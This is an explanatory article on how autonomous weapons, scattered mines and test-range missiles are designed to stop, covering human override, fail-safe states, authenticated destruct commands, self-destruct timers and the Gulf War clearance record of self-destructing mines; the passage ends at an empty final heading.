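# Fail-Safe Design, Human Override and Maintenance of Autonomous Weapons

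## What stopping an autonomous weapon involves

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Its builders have to plan for attacks that should not go ahead. The operator may have sent the weapon to the wrong place, a sensor may have failed, civilians may have walked into the area, or a ceasefire may have begun while the weapon was still searching. *Human override* is a command by which a person stops or replaces what the weapon is doing. *Fail-safe* design means that a fault or loss of contact puts the weapon into the least harmful state available, called the safe state. This may mean holding fire, flying home, idling or self-destructing. If the weapon's software was trained on data, somebody also has to keep it accurate in service, because a stop command is a poor remedy for a weapon that regularly misidentifies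 targets.

### Who picks the target

The usual vocabulary comes from the Pentagon's policy directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its categories depend on who picks the target, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. A *semi-autonomous weapon* attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected (a human "in the loop"). An *autonomous weapon* selects them itself (a human "out of the loop"). An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon* also selects them itself, but gives the operator a way to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable (a human "on the loop"). These are American terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists no internationally agreed definition, although states at the UN weapons talks settled on basic elements of one in September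 2026, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre classes the American HARM missile as semi-autonomous because the crew fires it at a radar they have chosen, and it homes in on that radar's signal. He classes the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, as autonomous because it patrols a wide area and attacks whichever enemy radar it detects. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande apply a stricter standard in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. They judged that nobody had yet fielded a drone with end-to-end autonomy, which for them includes planning the route, navigating without GPS and choosing how to strike, but that Russia's V2U came closest.

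The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which can carry out a whole mission while an operator watches and can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The military user therefore reportedly runs a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, and a change of procedure could presumably return it to operator-supervised autonomy.

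None of these labels determines whether anyone can stop the weapon. Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target, but that person usually cannot recall the missile after launch. Other semi-autonomous weapons perform one task and then wait for approval before the next. Scharre argues that this wait is a safeguard because a person can halt a failing weapon before it attacks again. In the worst case, an unsupervised autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

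### Three ways to stop

A weapon can stop because a person orders it to, because it reaches a limit of time or area, or because it detects a fault in itself.

A stop order works only if somebody notices the problem, works out what to do and gets the order through. Scharre treats the time these steps take as a main component of risk. He defines "damage potential" as the harm a system could do between when it begins to fail and when a person corrects it. This potential grows with the speed of the weapon's attacks, the ammunition it carries and the distance it can cover. He gives the example of a self-driving car, where a brake and steering wheel add real safety at low speed with an attentive driver, but very little at highway speed in dense traffic with an inattentive one. Operators are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise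 doubt.

A time or area limit can stop a weapon without a radio link or an alert operator. The designer or commander sets a duration, a boundary or both, and the weapon stops when it reaches the limit. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or obtain new input from the operator. However, a limit cannot respond to events that occur before it is reached. A drone allowed to search for targets for forty minutes will keep searching even if something goes wrong in the first five.

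Fault detection is meant to fill that gap. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalog of requirements for people who build or audit AI systems, distinguishes two responses to a detected error. The system can tolerate the fault and keep its basic functions going for a short time, or it can enter a fail-safe state. For example, when a self-driving car's software suddenly cannot locate an object ahead, the car may briefly disregard the bad reading if the last known distance was large for its speed. Otherwise it should brake at once.

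Detecting a failure is the hard part, because a confident mistake is harder to notice than a dead sensor. In one experiment that Scharre describes, image-recognition networks classified patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, so checking the software's own confidence would not have revealed the errors. Handing control to a person after a fault is not always safe either. In 2009 the airspeed indicators of Air France Flight 447 froze, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots took over an aircraft that was flying normally. They misread its behaviour and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

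### What a stop function must do

Factories have long experience with stop buttons. For AI systems with high safety needs, Poretschkin and colleagues require a dedicated stop function, which they base on ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots. The function must:

- take priority over every other function of the system;
- shut down all threats from the parts that the system controls;
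- give people a way to control threats that arise from the system;
- stay active until someone resets it;
- allow a reset only by explicit confirmation.

On a weapon, priority means the stop interrupts any targeting routine, even during an attack. Lasting effect means the stop stays in force when the next ordinary message arrives. Because a reset needs explicit confirmation, a reboot or a restored radio link cannot restart the attack. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a factory robot that works this way. It stops when something breaks a light beam around its work area or someone presses the emergency button, and stays stopped until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged it at the control panel.

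The designer also has to choose how the machine physically stops, based on an assessment of the risks. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on the governance of robots, lists the three categories in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1: cut the power at once, slow the machine down under control and then cut the power, or halt it with the power still on. Emergency stops generally have to end with the power off, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, notes an exception for machines that become more dangerous without power. A legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall on someone, so the safe state of the factory humanoid is to stand still and balance with its motors running.

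### Why weapons are harder

Stopping a weapon in flight, like stopping a humanoid robot, can cause harm, and the harm can be worse. A drone that loses power falls, with its warhead, on whatever is below. If it circles, it uses up its fuel, and if it flies home, it carries explosives back over its own side's troops. A defensive gun that holds its fire may leave a ship's crew exposed to an incoming missile. The U.S. Department of Defense directive allows for such harm. Under it, designers should reduce unintended engagements (force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack) to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. The directive expressly does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never attacking anything.

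The larger difference is that a weapon has an enemy who could gain by interfering with its stop control. In a factory, hardly anyone gains by disabling the emergency button or pressing it without cause, so the button can be big, red and within everyone's reach. Poretschkin and colleagues presume that anyone should be able to use the stop, and they require a detailed justification from any designer who restricts it to certain people. Weapon designers have to presume that access should be restricted, because the people nearest to the weapon are often the people it is attacking.

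The simplest interference is *jamming*, in which the enemy transmits noise on the frequencies that the weapon's receiver uses so that genuine messages no longer get through. Jamming requires power and proximity but no knowledge of codes. Some drones use cameras and recognition software to navigate under jamming, so they can keep flying when nobody can send them commands. Outlook India points out that this alone does not make them autonomous weapons, since an operator may still have picked the target.

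*Spoofing* means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine, and it need not involve the command link. A weapon that depends on satellite navigation to stay inside a boundary can cross it if counterfeit navigation signals keep its calculated position inside. An enemy can also attack more directly by forging a command. Scharre recounts that in 2015 two hackers showed they could remotely control the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. Any remote stop command gives an enemy a similar opening if its authentication is weak.

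That check is *authentication*, which confirms that a message comes from an authorised sender and that nobody has altered it. In one common arrangement, the operator's station and the weapon hold the same secret key. The station uses a mathematical function to compute a short tag from the message and the key, then sends the tag with the message. The weapon's computer repeats the calculation and carries out the order only if its result matches the tag it received. An enemy without the key cannot produce the right tag for a new message, and if the enemy alters an old message, its tag no longer matches.

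An enemy can still record a genuine stop order and rebroadcast it in a later battle, because its authentication tag remains valid. Designers guard against these *replay attacks* by including a running number or the time in every message, so that the weapon rejects old ones. Even with authentication, someone who captures a weapon may be able to extract its key, and a jammer can keep a genuine order from reaching the weapon.

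### Two opposite errors

A stop system can fail in two opposite ways. The weapon may keep operating after its own side orders it to stop, or it may stop because the enemy ordered it to. Most measures against one failure make the other more likely.

If a weapon continues its mission when it receives no signal, a jammer can block the order to stop, and a weapon that is attacking the wrong people will keep attacking them. If the weapon is instead designed to stop when it receives no signal, the same jammer can disable every such weapon within range without breaking any encryption.

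Designers can make the choice less stark with a *heartbeat signal*, a repeated "continue" message whose absence for a set time triggers the safe state, but they must then set the time limit. With a five-second limit, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers only 150 metres after losing contact, but a hill that blocks the signal for six seconds ends the mission. A ten-minute limit keeps hills and brief jamming from ending the mission, but lets the drone fly 18 kilometres after losing contact.

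Checks on the stop order involve the same trade-off. If the weapon accepts a stop only with a flawless message, a current key and the consent of two officers, an enemy is unlikely to forge one, but a sergeant with a bad radio who sees the weapon turning towards a friendly column is also unlikely to stop it. A simple code that every radio in the unit can send would make it easier for the sergeant to stop the weapon, but also for an enemy who has captured one of the radios. Fault detection involves a similar trade-off, because a sensitive detector will trip on decoys and interference that the enemy can produce at will, while a tolerant one misses real errors.

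This is usually true, but a second radio channel on another frequency can reduce both errors at once, though it adds expense and weight. Once the designers have chosen the hardware, adjusting the settings mostly lowers the risk of one error while raising the risk of the other.

Whether it is worse for a weapon to fail to stop or to stop when it shouldn't depends on the type of weapon and how many there are. A single-use munition that fails to stop does its damage once. Identical weapons share the same flaws, and Scharre warns that large numbers of them could turn on friendly forces at the same time. He cites a real shared failure, which ended harmlessly, in which eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line, because of an interaction that testing had missed. Similarly, an enemy who learns to forge one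 stop order may be able to halt a whole fleet.

### Losing accuracy without a fault

Learned software can also start making errors while every part of the weapon still works. Such software is usually a neural network, a very large set of numbers adjusted by training on examples, and it performs well on inputs that resemble those examples. If the enemy repaints its vehicles, snow covers the ground, or the unit fits a different camera, accuracy can fall even though the numbers have not changed since delivery. This is called *drift*, and a technician testing the hardware will not detect it.

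Users or enemies can also change software that keeps learning in service. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns from the people who talk to it and starts to produce expletives after taking in large numbers of them. They count it as partly unavailable, even though it still answers promptly, because it no longer does what its owners wanted. An enemy who controls what a learning weapon's sensors pick up could try to change its behaviour in the same way.

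The usual remedy is to retrain the network on newer data and install the result. The new version may fail at something the old one did well, so testers have to repeat their earlier tests, a practice called *regression testing*. The update also needs authentication at least as much as a stop order does, because a forged update could rewrite the stop function.

Someone has to notice the decline before any of this can happen. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, when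 not knowing may be reasonable, but it would be worrying for a weapon already in the field.

Four questions help describe how a particular weapon handles these issues. What triggers the stop: an order, a time limit, a boundary or a fault? Who can trigger it, and what prevents an impostor from doing so? What does the weapon do when it receives no messages at all? How do its owners keep it working correctly after it leaves the factory?

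## Mines and torpedoes that must disarm themselves

A sea mine attacks without an operator. Once laid, it explodes when a ship strikes it, whatever flag the ship flies. The US directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, but the diplomats who tried to regulate mines in 1907 faced much the same problem. They had no dependable way to control a mine remotely, so they required mines to disarm themselves.

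### The rules of 1907

Hague Convention VIII deals with contact mines, which go off when a hull touches them. The delegates conceded in the preamble that they could not ban these mines, so they restricted them. In the text that the U.S. State Department publishes, Article 1 forbids:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them;
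- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings;
- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark.

Drifting mines must disarm themselves within a time limit that starts when human control ends, much like a heartbeat timer in a modern drone. The rules for anchored mines and torpedoes depend on an event instead. A designer can satisfy the anchored-mine rule with a switch held closed by the pull of the mooring cable. If the cable breaks, a spring opens the switch and cuts the firing circuit.

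The convention set no fixed deadline for disarming an anchored mine that stayed on its mooring. Article 3 committed warring states only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless "within a limited time". Navies whose mines did not yet meet the rules promised to convert them as soon as possible, but no date was set. The convention also applied only if every state fighting in a war had joined it, so if one had not, it bound none of them.

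The 1907 Hague Convention VIII took effect for its first parties on 26 January 1910, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank (*Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*). A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also does not cover influence mines, which react to a passing ship's magnetic field or noise rather than to contact. The study still concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their practice.

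### A timer and a battery

The rules for land mines are more exact. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, is part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It has 106 parties, according to the UN's membership list, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Under Amended Protocol II's Technical Annex, at most 10% of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or rockets may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

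Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits, unless soldiers place them inside a marked and fenced area, keep watch over it and clear it before they leave. The rule is looser for anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance, which need a disarming mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no maximum failure rate.

*Self-destruction* means the mine blows itself up, normally on a timer. *Self-deactivation* means it stops working because a component it depends on, such as a battery, runs out permanently. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report to Congress on American mines in the 1991 Gulf War, quotes an Army field manual on how the timer works. At launch the mine receives a physical arming signal, such as the spin of an artillery shell, and an electronic one that also starts the self-destruct clock. After a delay that lets it come to rest, the mine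 tests its circuits, and about 0.5% of mines fail and explode at once. The rest stay live until something sets them off or the clock reaches 80 to 100% of the chosen time. A mine set for four hours can therefore self-destruct after three hours and twelve minutes.

The timer works only if the clock, the circuit and the detonator all work at the right moment. The backup relies only on the battery running down, which happens within 90 to 120 days whether or not anything else in the mine still works. Without electricity, these mines cannot fire. The designer mainly has to avoid fitting a battery that lasts too long. The explosive stays in the ground, however, because the protocol requires only that the device no longer function as a mine.

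### The sum for 10,000 mines

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines that only just meet both limits. The timer fails in 1,000 of them. After 120 days no more than 10 may still work, so the battery backup may fail in at most 10 of those 1,000, or 1%:

P(live after 120 days) = P(timer fails) × P(battery lasts too long, given that the timer failed) = 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The second factor is the battery's failure rate among mines whose timers have already failed, which may differ from its rate across the whole batch. Suppose 1% of all the batteries, 100 in total, last too long. If battery and timer failures are unrelated, about a tenth of those 100 mines will also have a failed timer, which leaves the permitted 10 live. But if a single fault causes both failures, all 100 mines stay live, ten times the limit. For example, a frozen clock might draw less current and keep the battery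 charged for longer. Even if only 20 of the 100 long-lived batteries come from such a fault, about 28 mines stay live, those 20 plus about a tenth of the other 80.

| Long-lived batteries that share a fault with the timer | Mines still live after 120 days |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 10 |
| 20 of 100 | about 28 |
| 100 of 100 | 100 |

In every row, 10% of the timers and 1% of the batteries would fail when tested separately. The protocol allows for this by setting a limit for the two mechanisms "in combination". A manufacturer can prove compliance by multiplying the two separate failure rates only if it also shows that the failures are unrelated.

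The Pentagon's figures were far better than the protocol demands. It told GAO that the timers worked 99.99% of the time and the battery backup more than 99.999%. Multiplied together, these rates imply about one live mine in a billion. They came from proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years, none of which remained live. That result shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one mine in 22,000 stays live. This would still be excellent, but the one-in-a-billion figure also assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently. At the claimed timer rate, only about seven of the 67,000 mines would have needed the backup, so the tests provided hardly any evidence about it unless technicians also tested the batteries separately.

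### What clearance teams found in Kuwait

US forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, the largest American combat use of such mines up to that time. Nearly all were Gators, which aircraft drop in cluster bombs that mix anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. The timers ran for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. At the claimed failure rate, about 12 of the mines should have failed to self-destruct. Kuwait then paid an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. Its teams reported 1,977 unexploded American self-destructing mines in that sector alone.

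In its reply to GAO, the Department of Defense called the company's data unreliable. The teams had reported finding 746 artillery-fired anti-tank mines (RAAMs), although US forces had fired only 432 during the war. Nobody has explained this discrepancy. Even without the RAAMs, the teams found 1,046 Gators, about 90 times as many as the claimed rate predicts for all the Gators dropped in the war. The Pentagon offered no count of its own, and its project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and judged the company's records thorough and accurate.

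Some of the mines may never have armed. In Gator tests that GAO cites, 3% of the anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived the landing failed to arm, and the protocol's limits cover only activated mines. Former employees of the company, most of them retired military bomb-disposal specialists, told GAO that the mines had failed to self-destruct and that the team had treated them as dangerous. The Army's 1998 field manual also contradicts the 99.99% figure that the Pentagon gave GAO. It put self-destruct failures at 2 to 5%, which is 200 to 500 times the Pentagon's rate.

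Terrain probably explains part of the gap. According to Army manuals, these mines are less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces, and 5 to 15% of scattered mines come to rest on their edges. Such conditions affect a whole minefield at once, so failures cluster, which a proving-ground average would hide. GAO also notes that every American mine since 1970 has used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design, so a weakness in one type could appear in the others.

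The Kuwait count does not show that the mines would have broken the protocol, which came five years later. The 1,977 mines are 1.7% of all those used, well under 10%, but the true share could be higher because GAO had no counts from Iraq or the other six sectors. Nearly half of the mines the teams reported were anti-tank types, which the numerical limits do not cover. It is harder to judge whether the backup worked, because nobody reported how many of the mines still had live batteries. The former employees described what they took to be Gators exploding more than a year after the war, with nothing nearby to trigger them. They guessed that the desert heat was responsible, which would mean that a mine with a flat battery can still kill.

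### The argument over self-destructing mines

Governments that want such mines argue that the mines delay attackers and push them into places where defenders can concentrate their fire, while requiring fewer soldiers and leaving little behind. A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in December 2025 makes this case and distinguishes "persistent" mines, which can remain dangerous indefinitely, from mines that reliably destroy and deactivate themselves (Department of War, 2025). The Kuwait findings cast doubt on "reliably", but the distinction still matters. If 2 to 5% of timers fail, only that share of the mines stays live, and the number falls further as batteries run down.

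Amnesty International USA objects that self-destructing mines are "equally indiscriminate", because the victim sets them off. A timer shortens the period of danger, but during that period an anti-personnel mine reacts to a farmer exactly as it does to a soldier. The Pentagon's argument about what remains after a war therefore does not refute Amnesty's objection.

The self-destruct charge is itself a danger to anyone nearby. In March 2026 Iranian state media showed what three weapons experts identified as the Gator's anti-tank mine. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. The Open Source Munitions Portal, a database of weapon photographs, notes that this mine has three self-destruct delay settings, so a person who finds one is unlikely to know when it will explode. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that moving the mine may also set it off.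 The campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, concluded that US forces "may have used" the mines in or near populated areas.

Hegseth's memorandum ended the Biden administration's restrictions on anti-personnel mines. Its interim policy permits only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a battery or similar backup, whether soldiers lay them by hand or scatter them. This is stricter than the protocol, which allows mines without timers in fenced, guarded areas. But the policy sets no geographic limits and lets regional commanders authorise use. It largely repeats the first Trump administration's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020). Hegseth ordered officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim rules remain in force until he signs one.

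In Europe the change has been more drastic. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left it, citing the threat from Russia. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine, which is still a member, tried to suspend the treaty during its war, but the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. A state that leaves this treaty but remains in Amended Protocol II may again lay mines without timers if it fences and guards them.

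Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). That total includes mines of every kind, so it does not show how dangerous self-destructing mines are.

### When the situation changes before the timer runs out

Like any time limit, a mine's timer works without a radio link but cannot respond to events. The mine stays active for the period its owners set when they laid it, even if a ceasefire begins the next day or the expected attack comes an hour after the minefield expires.

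American troops met this problem in 1991. According to an Army review that GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and advancing ground units found themselves inside minefields they had not known about. Even when a minefield was on record, a Pentagon fact sheet called its location and remaining time "next to impossible to obtain and pass" to ground commanders. The timers may have been working, but a mine with ten days left still endangered troops on both sides.

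Reviews after the war asked for scatterable mines that commanders could switch off to let their own troops through and then switch on again. The American policies of 2020 and 2025 both encourage the armed forces to acquire such systems. If the switch worked by radio, however, an enemy could jam it to keep the mines live when their owners wanted to cross, or forge an "off" command before an assault. Keeping the timer and the battery backup would at least limit how long jamming could keep the mines live.

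## Destruct commands for missiles in flight

American test ranges already use the kind of radio off-switch that the reviews after the Gulf War called for in mines. When a missile on test veers towards a town or a shipping lane, a safety officer on the ground can end its flight by radio. The onboard equipment that carries out the command is called a *flight termination system*. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets the requirements for these systems. The military ranges drew it up with NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

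An override is easier to build for a test range than for combat. The range staff know the launch time in advance, they keep people out of the danger area, and normally no enemy is trying to jam or forge the command. They can therefore treat a missile that fails to stop as a much worse error than the loss of a healthy one, which mainly costs money.

### From the console to the charge

A commanded termination has five steps:

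1. Tracking equipment and the missile's own data transmissions show the safety officer where it is and what condition it is in.
2. The officer judges that the missile threatens a protected area and gives two commands at the console, Arm and then Terminate.
3. An encoder converts each command into a signal, and a ground transmitter sends it.
4. Two receivers on the missile decode the signal separately. Neither accepts Terminate without a valid Arm command before it.
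5. Each receiver passes the order directly to a device that fires a charge, closes fuel valves or moves the control surfaces.

The range's own staff normally operate the console, and the team testing the missile may not activate the termination system without the staff's approval. Putting range staff in control presumably helps because the team, after years of work on the missile, might want to give it a few more seconds to recover.

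How the flight is ended depends on the vehicle. On a solid-fuel rocket, a charge breaks open the motor so it loses pressure and thrust. A liquid-fuel rocket has to disperse its propellant, unless the range accepts an engine shutdown or a parachute. For a drone, the Council suggests that moving the control surfaces to make it lose controlled flight may be better than using explosives. In every case the termination must be irrevocable, which is stricter than the factory rule that a stop lasts until someone resets it.

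Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the destruct command and the termination of the flight. A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second covers 250 metres in that time. If the officer needs three seconds to read the display and decide, the missile covers another three kilometres, so the range must set its limits well short of the area it is protecting. With a slower system, the range can allow fewer flight paths.

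No single failure may disable the system. The two receivers have separate batteries, cables and connectors. Where there is room, engineers mount them far apart and at different angles, so that the same impact or vibration is less likely to disable both. The receivers may share an antenna, which the Council exempts because it is a passive part. Across 95% of the directions around the missile, the radio signal must be at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) stronger than the receivers need, because a missile out of control may be pointing anywhere.

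### From tones to encrypted messages

Older receivers respond to audio tones on a radio signal. One pair of tones means Arm and another means Terminate. Random noise is unlikely to produce both pairs in the right order, but these receivers cannot identify the sender of a correct sequence or the vehicle it was meant for.

In March 1999 the US Air Force lost a Global Hawk, a $45 million reconnaissance drone then in development, to a termination command meant for a different test. Another Air Force team was trying out the command more than 100 miles away, and the drone, which had nothing wrong with it, responded. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, it rolled onto its back at 400 miles per hour, shut down its engine, erased its classified data and dived into the California desert. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that the drone received both the arm and the destruct command, so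 the rule that Arm must come first did not protect it.

The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, FlightGlobal reported. Nellis and the drone's home range at Edwards were in separate frequency areas and did not have to coordinate for daily operations. The programme manager, Bob Ettinger, quoted by Guy Norris, said the drone was flying high enough to pick up the other team's signal. The Air Force changed its procedures, but they work only if everyone transmitting within radio range follows them.

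*The Design and Development of the Prototype Enhanced Flight Termination System* reports that engineers had already built more secure receivers for large launchers and the space shuttle. These "high-alphabet" receivers required a pattern of eleven characters, each made of tones. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results* (Tow and Arce, 2008) describes them as secure but not encrypted. After the Global Hawk crash, and another unintended termination in November 2001, the ranges developed an encrypted system.

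The new system sends a digital message containing the command, a sequence number, and the identities of the range, transmitter and vehicle. Triple DES, a standard cipher of the time, authenticates the message. The sequence number guards against replay attacks, and extra bits let the receiver correct some errors caused by interference. Such a receiver would probably have ignored the Nellis signal, which was meant for another vehicle. On 16 October 2007, the system passed a live test in Florida by terminating an AMRAAM air-to-air missile in flight.

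Encryption also made more work for technicians, who had to load secret keys and store the equipment in locked cabinets or controlled rooms. NASA staff needed approval from headquarters before they could test a receiver. Encryption added a way for the override to fail, because a receiver with the wrong key will reject a genuine command. The 2025 edition of RCC 319 no longer covers high-alphabet receivers, but it still allows plain tone receivers alongside encrypted ones.

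### When the signal or the power fails

A basic command system acts only when it receives a command, so a missile that loses contact flies on. Engineers can add a fail-safe that issues Arm and Terminate automatically if the supply voltage stays too low for a set time (10 to 20 milliseconds for encrypted receivers) or if the missile loses a monitoring signal from the ground that serves as a heartbeat. How long the signal may be missing depends on how the vehicle flies.

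The power fail-safe must act while the equipment can still carry out the order. The Council therefore requires it to trigger in half the time a component could survive the drop in voltage. If an onboard computer would fail after one millisecond of low voltage, the fail-safe must act after half a millisecond.

With a fail-safe, a faulty receiver could destroy a healthy missile. To prevent this, engineers can connect the two receivers so that each sends the other an "inhibit" signal while it detects no problem. If receiver A loses the ground signal but receiver B still has it, B's inhibit signal stops A from terminating the flight, and the officer can still send commands to the missile through B. If both lose the ground signal, both inhibit signals stop and the missile destroys itself. The fail-safe must never block a command from the officer.

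The fail-safe normally stays off until just before or shortly after the missile moves, so that a brief power loss on the launch pad does not set off the charge near the crew. On some drones with an autopilot, it may act only after both the ordinary control link and the separate termination link are lost.

A fail-safe can also reduce the range's requirements for other parts. A dead battery is very dangerous if it leaves no way to stop a stray missile, but less so if it ends the flight. In exchange, the missile's owner must accept the risk of losing a working missile and show that the loss would not endanger people. This trade-off is reasonable on a test range, but not where an enemy is jamming.

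### Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand times

The Council requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. The same figure appears in the FAA's launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). This means that the system may fail at most once in 1,000 attempts on average, and that a less reliable system would have no more than a 5% chance of producing the same evidence.

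The most direct evidence would be a long run of terminations without a failure. If a system works with probability R, the chance of n successes in a row is R^n, provided the trials are independent. For a system that only just reaches 0.999, that chance has to fall to 5% or less:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = −2.9957 / −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2

The engineers would therefore need 2,995 successful terminations with no failures, or about 4,740 trials in total if one failed. The Pentagon could test almost 67,000 scatterable mines, but destroying 2,995 missiles to test a receiver is impractical.

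Redundancy reduces the number considerably. Suppose a missile has two identical chains of receiver, battery and charge, and either can end the flight. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 1,000 times when each fails about 3.2% of the time, because 0.0316 × 0.0316 = 0.001. The same formula then asks for only 94 successful trials of a single chain:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9684) ≈ 93.2

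As with the mine's timer and battery, this depends on the failures being unrelated. If only 5% of each chain's failures come from a cause that disables both chains, such as a bad batch of parts, the combined failure rate rises to about 2.5 in 1,000. This is why the separate cables and different mounting angles matter. Two copies of the same software share every mistake, so the Council requires independent checks of the software before production and after every change.

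Component tests supply much of the remaining evidence. Manufacturers run each electronic unit through at least ten heating and cooling cycles to expose early faults, then eight more as an acceptance test. They put sample units through at least 24 cycles over a wider range, from −34°C to 71°C or beyond, and test them for vibration and shock. If a manufacturer moves its factory or stops production for more than three years, it generally has to requalify the component.

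The Council considers the 0.999 requirement met if a system follows the standard's design rules and passes the component tests and a preflight check of the whole system. The figure is therefore a prediction, which is good only if the tests reproduce the conditions in a missile that is breaking up. It does not account for the chance that the officer hesitates or misreads the display. FAA guidance in the Federal Register (2025) also provides for systems of reduced reliability, so the figure does not apply to every commercial launch.

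### Destruct decisions without a person

Some rockets now carry an *autonomous flight termination system*, which compares the rocket's position and motion with limits that engineers loaded before launch and ends the flight if the rocket crosses one, without waiting for a human command. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that SpaceX first used such a system on a Falcon 9 launch on 19 February 2017. General Jay Raymond, then head of Air Force Space Command, expected it to save money and time because launches would need less radar and less data from the rocket.

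The main American launch ranges, at Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California, plan to rely mostly on onboard systems after 1 October 2030. According to Defense Daily, they will support destruct commands until then only for existing test programmes, and any programme that needs one afterwards will have to provide its own equipment.

An onboard system doesn't need to receive a destruct command, so it has no command link for anyone to jam or forge. It also removes the officer's reaction time. But its decision depends on accurate navigation, since a false position could cause it to destroy a healthy rocket or spare a stray one. The Council requires at least two independent tracking sources, with no gap in the data longer than three seconds, and suggests a separate circuit that can end the flight if the computers stop working. The Council allows an onboard system to replace the command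 system only with specific approval for the mission, vehicle and range.

Like any preset limit, it also would not stop a rocket that is flying perfectly towards a target that nobody should be attacking.

### A destruct command for nuclear missiles

A missile launched by mistake or without authority may fly perfectly, so it can be stopped only if a person decides to destroy it and can send the command. In 1990, American nuclear missiles in service had no destruct command, although the same types carried one in tests. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who says that Strategic Air Command, which ran the land-based missiles, refused to add one because it feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight.

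The physicist Sherman Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argued that engineers could overcome this danger. He noted that a safety officer had come within seconds of destroying a Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, during a test. He also pointed to a 1971 agreement that required the United States and the Soviet Union to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" any of their own nuclear weapons launched by accident or without authorisation. Frankel searched archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how to do this after launch.

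His proposed system would detect the launch, determine whether it was authorised, send a destruct code by satellite and tell the target country what was happening. He calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in high orbit would be strong enough to reach the warheads. The expensive parts would be the satellites and the changes to the warheads' re-entry vehicles.

The simplest method would be to disarm the warhead in flight, but the target country would still see it coming and might retaliate. Frankel therefore preferred destroying it in space, where that country's radar or satellites could confirm the explosion. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an empty stretch of ocean, climb and broadcast its position.

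### The danger of a stolen code

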